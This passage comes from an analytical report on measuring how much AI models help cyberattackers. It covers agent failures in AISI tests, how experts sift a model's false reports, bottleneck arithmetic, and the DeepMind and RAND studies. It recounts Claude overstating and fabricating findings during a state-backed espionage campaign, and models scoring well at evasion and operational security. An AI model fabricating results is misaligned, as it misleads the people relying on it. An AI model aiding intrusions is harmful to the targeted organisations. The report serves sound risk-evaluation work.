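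Mythos Preview's average suggests a similar barrier in AISI's network. Its three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed across ten attempts, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6's average. Perhaps many runs stalled near the middle, and those that got past it tended to finish. The averages aren't enough to confirm this, since the failed runs might have stopped at widely different places. They also don't show whether the agents stalled because they lacked knowledge or because they lost track of the task.

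When a model gets stuck early in a task, its skill at the later steps also goes untested. Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial control systems. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. A person who could get it through that part might have found it useful for the later steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, though the earlier failure had given little indication of how close that result was.

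### Whether better software removes the faults

One objection is that agent faults are temporary. Developers can write software that detects when an agent is stuck in a loop, restarts frozen programs and repeats the plan to the agent, and newer models make fewer such mistakes. If the software does everything an untrained helper could do, a failed autonomous test is better evidence that a novice using the model would fail too.

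Even beginners now build in some of these repairs. All 18 teams in the introductory part of Xi and colleagues' competition gave their agents such safeguards, typically including loop detection and automatic retries. *Sentry* (2026) describes software that monitors an agent and gives it corrective advice when it seems to need help. The software's decisions about when to intervene matched those of human annotators 94.5% of the time on 200 excerpts from agents' runs. Agents also correct some mistakes without help. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and Chen, 2026) examines 1,403 errors in computer-use and web tasks and recommends saving outside help for errors that the agent is unlikely to fix itself.

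Results from 2026 give the reply considerable support. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as often as the version AISI had tested a month earlier. Sperisen and colleagues gave Claude Code, an agent that runs commands directly, hacking challenges that people had struggled with in an earlier trial, even with 2025 chatbots. Using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the agent solved each challenge in under an hour.

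The agent in the same study still had faults. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, but a person had to provide "some minimal human oversight to work around hung processes". A novice could give that kind of help. The study's summary does not specify how many challenges needed it or whether the agent would have recovered if left alone. A strictly autonomous test might therefore have recorded some failures on challenges that anyone able to install Claude Code could have solved with its help.

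The limits an evaluator sets can also cause failures. AISI uses a simple agent and caps most of its shorter tasks at 2.5 million tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, to compare models over time. It acknowledges that this understates what models can do. GPT-5.5 did not always solve one of AISI's six longest tasks under the cap, but it succeeded on every attempt without it. A user could have repaired that failure just by paying for more computing.

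Other faults have proved harder to remove. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun et al., 2026) examined agents, mostly using models from late 2025, in two attack scenarios on a simulated company network. In one version, a professional penetration tester who had solved each scenario gave the agent an ordered list of subtasks. Five AI judges then read the record of each agent's best run and looked for the cause of the agent's difficulties.

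In the first scenario, the expert's list seemed to help. Across four leading models, 5 of 20 judgements were that the agent had failed to change its approach meaningfully after a setback, compared with all 20 when the agent had only the overall objective. In the second scenario, all 20 judgements were that the agent had failed in this way even with the expert's list, and no agent reached the last three of the ten subtasks. The agents often reworded a command or switched tools but kept the assumption that had caused the setback, for example that one account's credentials would work for another.

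Unlike a person watching a run, a list written in advance can't respond to what goes wrong. Lohrasbi and colleagues did not test help from a person watching, so the agents' persistence does not show that a remark would have failed. The timing of help may also matter. In a game where an agent had to make tools, *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) varied how many times the agent could fail before asking a person for help. Allowing three failures instead of one cut the person's share of the harder task from nearly 30% to 10%. But too much autonomy made the agent more likely to reach a state it could not get out of by itself.

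Better software narrows the gap between how an agent performs alone and how it performs with an untrained helper, but only if evaluators use that software. Reflection AI tested Beam with an untuned agent, and an attacker can run the model with software written after the test. A failure caused by missing knowledge is likely to last longer than one caused by the software, although fine-tuning or better reference material could fix that too.

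### Labelling failures and rerunning them

Evaluators could learn much more from failed tests by recording the step at which each run stopped and the likely cause. Lohrasbi and colleagues sorted failures into poor planning, badly executed commands, mistaken beliefs about progress, failure to recover and faults in the surrounding software. These categories are a useful start, but they do not separate missing knowledge from other causes. For example, a bad plan might come from ignorance of how networks work or from forgetting something the agent had already learned.

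The labels are also uncertain. At least four of the five judges agreed on the main cause in only 12 of the 23 runs compared, and no human expert checked the verdicts. Even a label that everyone accepts is a guess about what would have happened if someone had intervened.

Evaluators can test that guess by restarting a failed run several times from a state saved just before it stalled. In some restarts, the agent continues alone. In others, someone without training in the field may make one remark, such as pointing out a repeated command, but may not suggest a method. In the rest, an expert supplies a missing fact or technique. Every restart gets the same extra time and computing. The restarts without help are essential because the agent might have recovered on its own.

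If the untrained person's remark often led to success where the agent alone kept failing, the agent's failure would be poor evidence that a novice using the model would fail. If only the expert's information helped, the failure would be better evidence about novices, but it would not show how much a skilled user could gain. If neither helped, the model probably lacked an ability that a brief intervention could not supply. To measure uplift, researchers would also need to test the helpers without the model, especially the experts, who might have finished the task alone.

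## Whether users can tell a model's good output from its bad

A person can repair an agent's mistake only after noticing it. Similarly, an unreliable model may be very useful to someone who can pick out its good answers, but it will be much less useful to others.

Suppose a model gives a right answer in one attempt out of twenty, and its attempts are independent. Fifty attempts then have a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of including at least one right answer, which a user who can recognise it will find. A user who can't recognise it has to pick an answer blindly, and has a 5% chance of picking a right one however many the model produces. An evaluator who ran the model only ten times would have a 60% chance of seeing it fail every time.

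Most users can tell good answers from bad ones some of the time. If 5% of a model's answers are right, and a user accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, the first answer the user accepts has a 32% chance of being right. If the user accepted only 1% of the wrong answers, the chance would be 83%. When a model rarely succeeds, rejecting wrong answers matters more than recognizing every right one.

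Repeated attempts also help less when they are not independent. If the model has learned something false about the task, all fifty answers may contain the same mistake, leaving even an expert with no correct answer to pick out.

### When trying the model first saves time

Checking takes time, so even a user who always recognises a right answer may do better without the model. Let p now be the chance that an answer is usable, h the time the user would need to do the work unaided, and c the time to prompt the model and check its answer. If the user tries the model once and does the work themselves when the answer is unusable, the average time is c + (1 − p) × h. Trying the model first therefore saves time when

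c < p × h

The same rule applies to a user who keeps asking until an answer is usable, because that takes c/p on average, which is less than h under exactly the same condition.

A skilled user might need ten hours to write a program alone and one hour to prompt a model and check its version. If the model's version is usable one time in five, trying it once saves an average of two hours of writing and takes one, so the model is worth trying. The average total falls to nine hours with one try, and to five if the user keeps asking until a version works. If prompting and checking took three hours, trying the model once would raise the average to eleven.

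Suppose a novice would need 200 hours to learn to do a task and cannot judge a model's version by reading it. They can find out whether it is right only by building the rest of their project around it, which takes 100 hours. If one version in five is right, finding a correct one this way would take 500 hours on average, so the novice would do better to spend the time learning. If they skip the check and use the first version, they have a one in five chance of success. That may still be better than their chance without the model, but asking for more versions doesn't improve it, because they can't tell which one is right.

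*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimated these quantities for OpenAI's models on 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations. Experts reported that the tasks took 404 minutes on average. Reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes, so a model had to produce good work about 27% of the time to be worth trying. The table shows the calculated speed of experts using a model relative to experts working unaided. A figure below 1 means that using the model wastes time.

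| Model | Work rated better than an expert's | Try once, then do it yourself | Keep trying until the work is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The calculation probably understates what an attacker would save, because it counts an output as good only if it beats an expert's, while an attacker just needs one that works. When other experts rated the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a human's, they considered only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. On that basis, more than 80% of all GPT-5's outputs were usable, and an expert willing to accept them would finish roughly twice as fast as one working unaided.

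However, nobody did the tasks this way. The calculation assumes that the reviewer always judges correctly, but human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. It also leaves out the damage from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses. The figures apply to experienced professionals doing well-specified work on a computer, since Patwardhan and colleagues excluded physical tasks and work that needs extensive tacit knowledge.

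Users can also misjudge whether a model is saving them time. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a METR trial in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. An attacker who makes this mistake might keep using a model that is slowing them down.

### How soon a mistake shows

The time needed to check a model's output differs greatly between fields. Someone can often run a piece of code immediately and see whether it works. If one attempt in twenty succeeds and each check takes five minutes, a user can expect to find a working version in 100 minutes. A mistake in a laboratory procedure may not show for weeks. If each check takes three weeks, the same success rate means more than a year of work, unless the user can run several experiments in parallel.

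A failed experiment is also harder to interpret than a failed program. The model's advice may have been wrong, or the user may have carried it out badly. A novice would have trouble telling which, especially when the advice is often wrong, as it was in Active Site's laboratory trial.

How easily users can check a model's output also varies within each field. A user can quickly look up a model's claim about published biology. In cybersecurity, an attacker can easily test an exploit on their own copy of a program, but a failed attempt on a live system may alert the defenders.

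### Experts sifting a model's claims about software

In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how he first tested the model on a flaw he had already found by hand. He gave it about 3,300 lines of code, told it what kind of flaw to look for and ran it 100 times. By his count, it found the flaw in 8 runs, reported no flaw in 66 and raised a false alarm in 28, though these figures add up to 102.

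A test that required a correct answer from a single run would usually have recorded a failure. But Heelan could spend almost no effort on the model's "no flaw" answers and examine only the runs that reported a flaw. About 22% of those were right.

He then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code and ran it another 100 times. It found the known flaw only once, but one of the other reports described a similar flaw that he had not known about. He put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50. An expert who took ten minutes to dismiss each false report would spend about eight and a half hours for each real flaw. Under the time rule, that is worthwhile if finding a flaw by hand would take longer.

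Heelan was well prepared to recognise the new flaw because he had been studying the same program and had just found a similar one. Even so, he noticed only later that some of o3's reports on the first flaw correctly described the obvious repair, which he had proposed himself, as inadequate. He doubted that he would have read every report closely enough to spot this.

The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices, have had to do this kind of sifting on a much larger scale. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes the work in blog posts including *The pressure* (2026). For years, the maintainers confirmed more than 15% of the suspected security flaws that outsiders reported. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, which Stenberg blamed largely on reports that AI had made up or misled people into writing. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.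 Even then, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

The bad reports suggest that many people who used models to look for flaws could not tell real flaws from invented ones. Some may not have tried, because a correct report could earn them money and the maintainers did most of the work of checking a wrong one. An attacker has more reason to check, because relying on an invented flaw wastes the attacker's own time.

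By May 2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day. Most were detailed and much better than the earlier ones, and Stenberg was spending nearly all his working time on them. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) describes a batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities that an Anthropic scanning service sent in November. The maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

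Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but only five identified one that the maintainers considered a security flaw, all of low severity. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a security flaw, which lowered that number. AI-assisted reports now often include a program that demonstrates the problem, which makes the problem much quicker to confirm. Someone still has to judge whether an attacker could use it, and Stenberg says both models and human reporters do this badly. Sifting through the reports can be worth the effort, since an Anthropic researcher had earlier used the same scanner to find one of the worst flaws found in curl in a long time.

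Attackers have also had to check a model's claims. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the intrusion mentioned earlier, in which Claude did most of the work. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated them. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to validate every result it claimed.

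Some of these claims were easy to check, because anyone can test a login by using it. In one example from Anthropic, an operator spent 2–10 minutes reviewing and approving 1–4 hours of Claude's work. In the least favourable case, ten minutes of review for one hour of work, using Claude would still save time if more than about 17% of its work were usable. This assumes that the operator would have needed the same hour to do the work, and it leaves out the effort of building the attack software.

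Anthropic's account is the main source for this, and it does not give the share of Claude's claims that were false. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, one outside expert found the need to correct invented findings believable. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted that Claude had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed. If she is right, the operators' judgement contributed more than Anthropic's figures suggest.

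### People who accept wrong answers

Other studies have found that people, including some with professional training, often fail to notice when an AI system is wrong. In a study described in AI Frontiers, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about each patient. For some cases, they also saw a prediction from an AI warning system. Compared with working without AI, participants were 53–67% better at telling emergencies from other cases when the predictions were most accurate, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading.

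Some of the system's worst errors were on cases that nurses handled easily without it, so knowing how to do a task alone was not enough to make them reject bad advice about it. However, the participants could not test a prediction, because they saw only records and could not examine the patient or wait to see what happened. The system was also a predictive tool, not a chatbot they could question, and a dozen licensed nurses are too few to show how professionals differ from students.

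Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested people recruited online on the questions GPT-5-mini was least confident about, including questions on general knowledge, long documents and spotting deception. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and then gave their own. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7% alone. They gained 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on questions it got wrong.

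These participants mostly failed to catch the model's errors, but they still received uplift because they adopted more right answers than they would have found themselves. Over-reliance tends to harm skilled users' results more than novices', since novices would have got most of the difficult steps wrong anyway. A novice can still lose time and materials by following bad advice.

Even in software, a quick check can mislead. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people using AI assistants wrote less secure code but felt more confident about its security. It describes a planned trial in which freelance developers repair vulnerable programs with and without a model. Participants can run visible tests as often as they like, and hidden tests then check whether each repair removed the weakness or only appeared to. In a pilot with eight PhD students,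 those working without a model submitted two false repairs and those using GPT-4o-mini submitted none. The difference was not statistically significant, and it went against the researchers' hypothesis.

A software repair is harder to check than an exploit. The repair has to withstand attacks the developer has not thought of, so passing a few tests is weak evidence that it is secure. An exploit has to work only once, and the attacker usually finds out whether it has. Evidence that developers overestimate the security of their code may therefore have little bearing on whether attackers can recognise a working exploit.

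### Choosing a score to match the user

The people who benefited from unreliable models in these cases were a vulnerability researcher, experienced maintainers and professional attackers, all working on software. Those who accepted wrong answers were mostly nursing students and online participants, and they could not test the answers they were judging. The two groups differed both in skill and in whether they could test answers, so the evidence does not show which mattered more.

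A quick, clear test can partly replace skill. A novice in a hacking competition can repeat a prompt until an answer looks right and then submit it, because the scoring system accepts or rejects it at once. A trained biologist may have to wait weeks to learn whether a plausible suggestion was wrong, though they can reject some bad suggestions without trying them.

If users can easily check answers, evaluators should report how often at least one of many attempts succeeds, and how many attempts a user could realistically check. If users can't easily check answers, the average success rate of a single attempt is a better guide. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts could be nearly useless by its average success rate but highly useful when only one of many attempts has to succeed.

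A user's ability to tell good output from bad matters less when an agent can run the checks itself. In Heelan's work, o3 had no tools and could not test its own reports, but an agent that can run code may discard its failed attempts before anyone sees them. If such an agent still fails after many attempts at a task with a clear test, a user who would only run the same test adds nothing. The user's judgement can still help where the agent has no reliable test, such as when someone has to decide which of 45 reported problems an attacker could use.

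## Whether help at one step changes the outcome of a whole attack

A model can give an attacker good help with one step and still leave them unable to finish the attack. How much the help matters depends on how likely the attacker was to fail at that step without it, and on how likely they are to complete the steps where the model doesn't help.

### Multiplying the steps

When an attack needs every step to succeed and the steps are independent, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, as in the five-step example earlier. Doubling the chance at any one step therefore doubles the chance of the whole attack. But no chance can rise above 1, so help at a step with chance p can multiply the chance of the whole attack by at most 1/p. If a person already succeeds at a step nine times in ten, help there can make them at most about 1.11 times as likely to complete the attack,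 while if they succeed only one time in 20, perfect help makes them 20 times as likely to complete it.

An attack can also have several bottleneck steps. For example, a person might have a 0.9 chance of success at two steps of a four-step attack and a 0.1 chance at the other two, and a model might be able to raise the chance at a bottleneck from 0.1 to 0.9.

| | One attempt at each step | Ten attempts at each step |
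|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.8% | 42% |
| Help at one bottleneck | 7.3% | 65% |
| Help at both bottlenecks | 66% | almost 100% |

With one attempt at each step, help at one bottleneck makes success nine times as likely, but the person still fails more than 90% of the time. Help at the remaining bottleneck multiplies the chance by nine again, which adds 58 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for the first. A model that removes one bottleneck may therefore look almost harmless until something else removes the other.

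Retries reduce the relative gain from help but can increase the absolute gain. With ten attempts at each step, help at one bottleneck makes success only 1.5 times as likely but adds 23 percentage points to the chance of success. This assumes that the attacker notices each failure and can try again from the same place. On a live network, a failure may force them to start again on another target. With one attempt at each step on each of 100 similar targets, the person in the example could expect about one success without help and about seven with help at one bottleneck.

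The rule that doubling the success rate at one step doubles the success rate of the whole attack also assumes that people who pass a step with help do as well afterwards as those who pass it unaided. They may well do worse, because someone who needed help with one step is probably weaker at later steps too. Doubling the number of people who pass the first step would then less than double the number who finish.

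### One model, different users

Bottlenecks differ from person to person, so the same help can matter a lot to one user and not at all to another. The invented attack below has three steps, and the model helps only with writing the necessary software. With its help, anyone has at least a 0.8 chance of completing that step.

| User | Finding a way in | Writing the software | Avoiding detection | Whole attack alone | With the model |
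|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Network administrator | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 4.9% | 39% |
| Programmer | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 6.3% | 6.3% |

The novice and the administrator both become eight times as likely to succeed, but the administrator's chance rises by 34 percentage points and the novice's by less than one. The programmer started with the best chance of the three but gains nothing.

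Who gains most from AI can also depend on the measure. The hacking platform Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in NeuroGrid, a three-day competition with 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams, and that the AI teams' advantage in solve rate was largest among lower-ranked teams. But *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that elite teams with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks in the same time, compared with up to 1.4 times across all teams. Elite teams may have gained mostly in speed because they could already solve most of the challenges without AI. The teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so neither comparison measures uplift.

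### Google DeepMind's search for costly phases

To find out where help would matter, evaluators first need to know which parts of an attack are hard. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, set out a method for this at Google DeepMind. They analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with data on past incidents, and chose seven representative kinds of attack:

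- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a system with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which targets a website's database
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages
- zero-day attacks, which use previously unknown flaws

They then used a standard model that divides an attack into seven phases. The attacker gathers information about the target (reconnaissance), prepares the malicious software (weaponisation), delivers it, exploits a weakness, installs the software, controls it remotely and carries out the aim of the attack.

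To find the costly phases, Rodriguez and colleagues used the security firm Mandiant's records of past breaches. They also asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about 13 high-impact attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. For each phase, the experts estimated how many days of work and how much money a typical Google security expert would need to repeat it without AI. In every case, a second expert either made separate estimates or commented on the first expert's. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000, and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost. Weaponisation was a bottleneck in nine cases and made up 36% of the cost on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and made up 19%.

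The experts priced the work of someone who could do all of it, so a costly phase is not necessarily one where a given person is likely to fail. A novice might fail completely at a phase that costs an expert very little.

The costs of an attack's steps add up, whereas their chances of success multiply, so help with one step can save at most that step's share of the total cost. If a model made weaponisation free, an attack with these average shares would still cost 64% as much as before, and the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. If the model made reconnaissance free as well, the budget would pay for about 2.2 times as many.

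Rodriguez and colleagues then chose 50 unpublished hacking challenges that tested skills needed at the bottlenecks. They ran an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on them, with up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11, including 4 of the 8 easy challenges but only 1 of the 12 hard ones. They judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at the time mainly offered attackers more speed and scale. That judgement is now out of date, because by November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in what appears to be the same set.

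The results also varied widely by skill. The model succeeded 40% of the time on operational security, which includes avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible, and 30% of the time on developing malware. It succeeded 11% of the time on gathering information and only 6% of the time on exploiting vulnerabilities. A test of a whole attack would probably have missed the model's relative strength at operational security, because the model would usually have failed before reaching the steps that require it.

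Rodriguez and colleagues found that existing tests focused heavily on exploiting vulnerabilities but often left out evasion, obfuscation and persistence (keeping access to a system after breaking in). They thought AI showed significant potential in these areas and in reconnaissance.

Their framework calls for measuring how much time and expertise a model saves at each bottleneck, and how easily it can repeat the work on other targets. However, their published results are success rates for a model working alone, which they used to identify where an attack might take less effort. They did not time people doing the same phase with and without the model.

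### The RAND trial for the UK AI Security Institute

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI. The trial measured how much AI helped people with whole attacks and with the individual questions that made up each attack. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people took part, half of them with access to AI. The models were o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025. Participants ranged from novices to technical users, some with a background in cybersecurity. They worked on three end-to-end attack chains, with challenges in network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

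The differences in completion rates between people with and without AI were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder chains. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was higher with AI by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants.

These estimates are imprecise. If half the participants were novices, the 95% margin of error on the 18 points could be as large as 22 points either way, and the difference between the two groups' gains is even less certain. Aguirre and colleagues describe the evidence that novices gained more as limited. If the difference is real, technical participants may have gained less because they could already do more of the easiest chain unaided. Like the network administrator in the example above, they might gain more than novices on a harder chain.

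AI helped novices most at the start of an attack, with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people some combination of basic skills and the motivation to carry on.

Completion rates can hide a large gain of this kind. Suppose AI doubled novices' chance of answering the first question from 30% to 60%, but only 2% of those who answered it could finish the rest. Their completion rate would rise from 0.6% to 1.2%. If a study had about 39 novices with AI and 39 without, there would be roughly a 50% chance that nobody in either group finished.

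Later steps are also harder to compare fairly. If participants had to answer the early questions before moving on, those who reached the later ones with AI may have been less able than those who got there without it. The same problem affects comparisons of speed. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times faster than novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times faster than those without it, though neither difference was statistically significant. If AI allowed some slower novices to finish, the 2.2 figure is an underestimate of how much it sped up the others.

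Refusals slowed people down too. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least one request, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore estimates what people gained from models with their safeguards in place. Someone using an open-weight model without safeguards would not lose time to refusals, though the model might be weaker.

The later steps soon stopped being obstacles. The participants had eight hours for these challenges, and Claude Code later solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost that Sperisen and colleagues put at less than $20. They did not run a new trial with novices. The challenges also had no active defenders, which they think future tests should include. An attacker on a defended network has to complete every step without being caught, and avoiding detection may become the new bottleneck.

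### Hundreds of firewalls and few deep intrusions

Outside a test, attackers can often choose their targets, and AI can help them find ones where the usually hard steps are easy. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), published by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes an attacker who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Firewalls control the traffic entering and leaving a network. The attacker, probably one person or a small group, spoke Russian and apparently wanted money. They had left their plans, source code and victim data on a publicly accessible server, so Amazon could see in detail how they worked.

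The attacker got in through login pages that were open to the internet and protected only by weak passwords. Amazon saw no sign of them exploiting flaws in the firewalls. They used AI services from at least two companies to plan attacks, write scripts and organise the results. Amazon judged the attacker's own technical skill to be low to medium, and thought that an operation of this size would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team.

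After getting through the firewalls, the attacker took over the central account systems of several organisations and tried to reach their backups, possibly in preparation for ransomware. However, they largely failed at anything beyond the most straightforward attacks. The AI produced technically accurate commands, but the attacker struggled when conditions differed from the plan, and could not work out why an exploit had failed or build a custom one. Their notes record repeated failures against systems that had been patched or closed off, and they then moved on to easier targets.

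AWS's account does not measure uplift, because the techniques were already well known and nobody knows what the attacker would have achieved with ordinary tools. There were fewer victims than firewalls, since some organisations had several.

The attacker's approach suggests a limit to the calculations above, which give each step a fixed chance of success even though the chance also depends on the target. If one network in 100 is poorly defended, someone who can check 50 by hand will probably find none. If AI helps them automate the work and check 50,000, they can expect to find 500, even if it doesn't improve their chance against any particular network.

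A test in which a model attacks one well-defended network would miss this form of uplift, because the model could fail the test and still be good at writing scripts that search for easier targets. But the model would be much less useful to someone who wanted to break into that particular network.

### Whether the obstacle only moves

One objection is that an attacker who gets help with one step will just get stuck at another. Novices in the RAND trial got help with the first questions but rarely completed the harder attacks, and the attacker in Amazon's account got through firewalls but was stopped by patched systems.

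Sometimes, though, an attacker who gets help with one step can complete the rest. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built Incalmo, a toolkit that turns a model's plans for attacking a network into specific commands. With it, models without special training in cybersecurity succeeded in multistage attacks on networks with dozens of machines. For those models and networks, turning plans into working commands seems to have been a major obstacle, and no other obstacle prevented success.

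Linking the steps together may also be the hardest part of an attack, and the multiplication leaves it out. According to Anthropic, the attackers in the espionage campaign disrupted in November 2025 used about as many techniques as attackers it considers medium risk. Anthropic still gave the campaign the maximum risk score because the attackers had built an agent that could coordinate the techniques. Someone who gets good help with each technique separately may still be unable to combine them into an attack, so an agent that combines them could make that help more valuable.

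The strength of the objection depends on how hard the remaining steps are. If a person has a one in 1,000 chance of completing one step, help with the other steps cannot raise their chance of completing the attack above one in 1,000. If their chance at that step is one in ten, the limit is one in ten. If a later tool removes the remaining bottleneck, the earlier help becomes much more valuable, as in the four-step example.

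Researchers could test the objection by giving people the solution to a step. In a trial with two suspected bottlenecks, one group would receive no solutions, two would each receive the solution to a different bottleneck, and a fourth would receive both. If either solution alone made little difference but both together made a large one, the obstacle would have moved from one step to the other, and the trial would show how much help was needed to get past it. The effect of each solution would also be a rough upper limit on what a model could add by completing that step. Other groups would use the model instead, to show how close it came to that limit.

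Some participants would also need to start partway through, with the access and information that the earlier steps would have given them. Researchers could then compare people with and without the model at the later steps, including people who would never have reached those steps otherwise. For each step and type of user, they would record how often people succeeded, how long they took, how many attempts they made and whether a failure ended the attack. Aguirre and colleagues similarly recommend focusing on bottleneck tasks where a small gain could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

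Data like these could replace some of the expert judgement in current risk models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) starts with attacks that use little or no AI and represents their risk as a network of linked probabilities. It then estimates how AI would change those probabilities, using models' scores on Cybench and another set of security tasks, BountyBench. Cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for one scenario, and the researchers also tried using language models to produce estimates for others. An approach like this can trace how help at one step affects the final outcome. But the benchmark scores don't measure how much a model's help improves a person's chance of completing a step, so someone still has to guess the size of that improvement.

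Trials also can't show how often each step stops real attackers. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a shared database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. It would help answer the objection if investigators recorded what each attack achieved and also, as Amazon did, where it stalled.

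## Whether information and planning count as uplift without execution

A model can help an attacker before they attempt any step by suggesting what to do, in what order and with what materials, even if the person does all the execution. Autonomous evaluations mostly score execution, so they provide little evidence about the value of this advice. Researchers have tried to measure its value by asking people to write attack plans with and without a model and having experts grade the plans. Researchers disagree about how much a better grade means.

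### What a model can add to a plan

Suppose an amateur engineer wants to build a radio transmitter for a weather balloon and finds three designs online. Each takes four months to build, and only one will work with the tools they have. If they pick designs at random until one works, they will need two attempts on average, or eight months. If a model builds nothing but points them to the right design 60% of the time, the average falls to 6.4 months. If they can make only one attempt, the model's advice raises their chance of success from 33% to 60%.

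Besides helping to choose a route, a model can gather instructions scattered across manuals, papers and forums, put the steps in a workable order, point out something the person has forgotten, and estimate how much time and material each step needs. If one part takes ten weeks to arrive, someone who knows this at the start can order it and get on with other work, rather than finding out at the end and having to wait.

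A test that scores execution misses most of what a model can contribute through information and planning. An agent that chose the right design but wired it badly would get the same zero as one that chose the wrong design. Evaluators also tend to do some of the planning themselves. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, they choose the target and tell the agent that there is a flag to find, so the agent never has to decide what is worth attacking. Completing a long attack shows some planning ability, but an agent that fails may still be a good planner.

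A plan causes harm only if someone carries it out, and even a perfect plan cannot raise a person's chance of success above their chance of completing the physical work. But it can save them months, which they may use for further attempts.

### Early trials at RAND and OpenAI

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND study of two unnamed models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers role-played planning a biological attack in one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two also had a model. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models, so these were not teams of novices.

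Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans on a 9-point scale. Each plan's viability was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores, so good logistics could not make up for unworkable biology. One team with access to a model scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, giving its plan a viability of 2.37.

Plans written with a model averaged 3.30 and plans written without one averaged 3.52, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The team scores imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. The study therefore does not rule out a modest gain, but no plan reached 7, where the scale's "satisfactory" band begins, and even a gain of 0.8 would have left the average plan far below that.

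The models' safeguards affected the result. One model refused many detailed questions, and most of the teams using it went back to searching the internet. The other answered more readily, but some teams lost time checking its answers. One team said this model had given them the information they needed, but it received the lowest score of the 12 teams.

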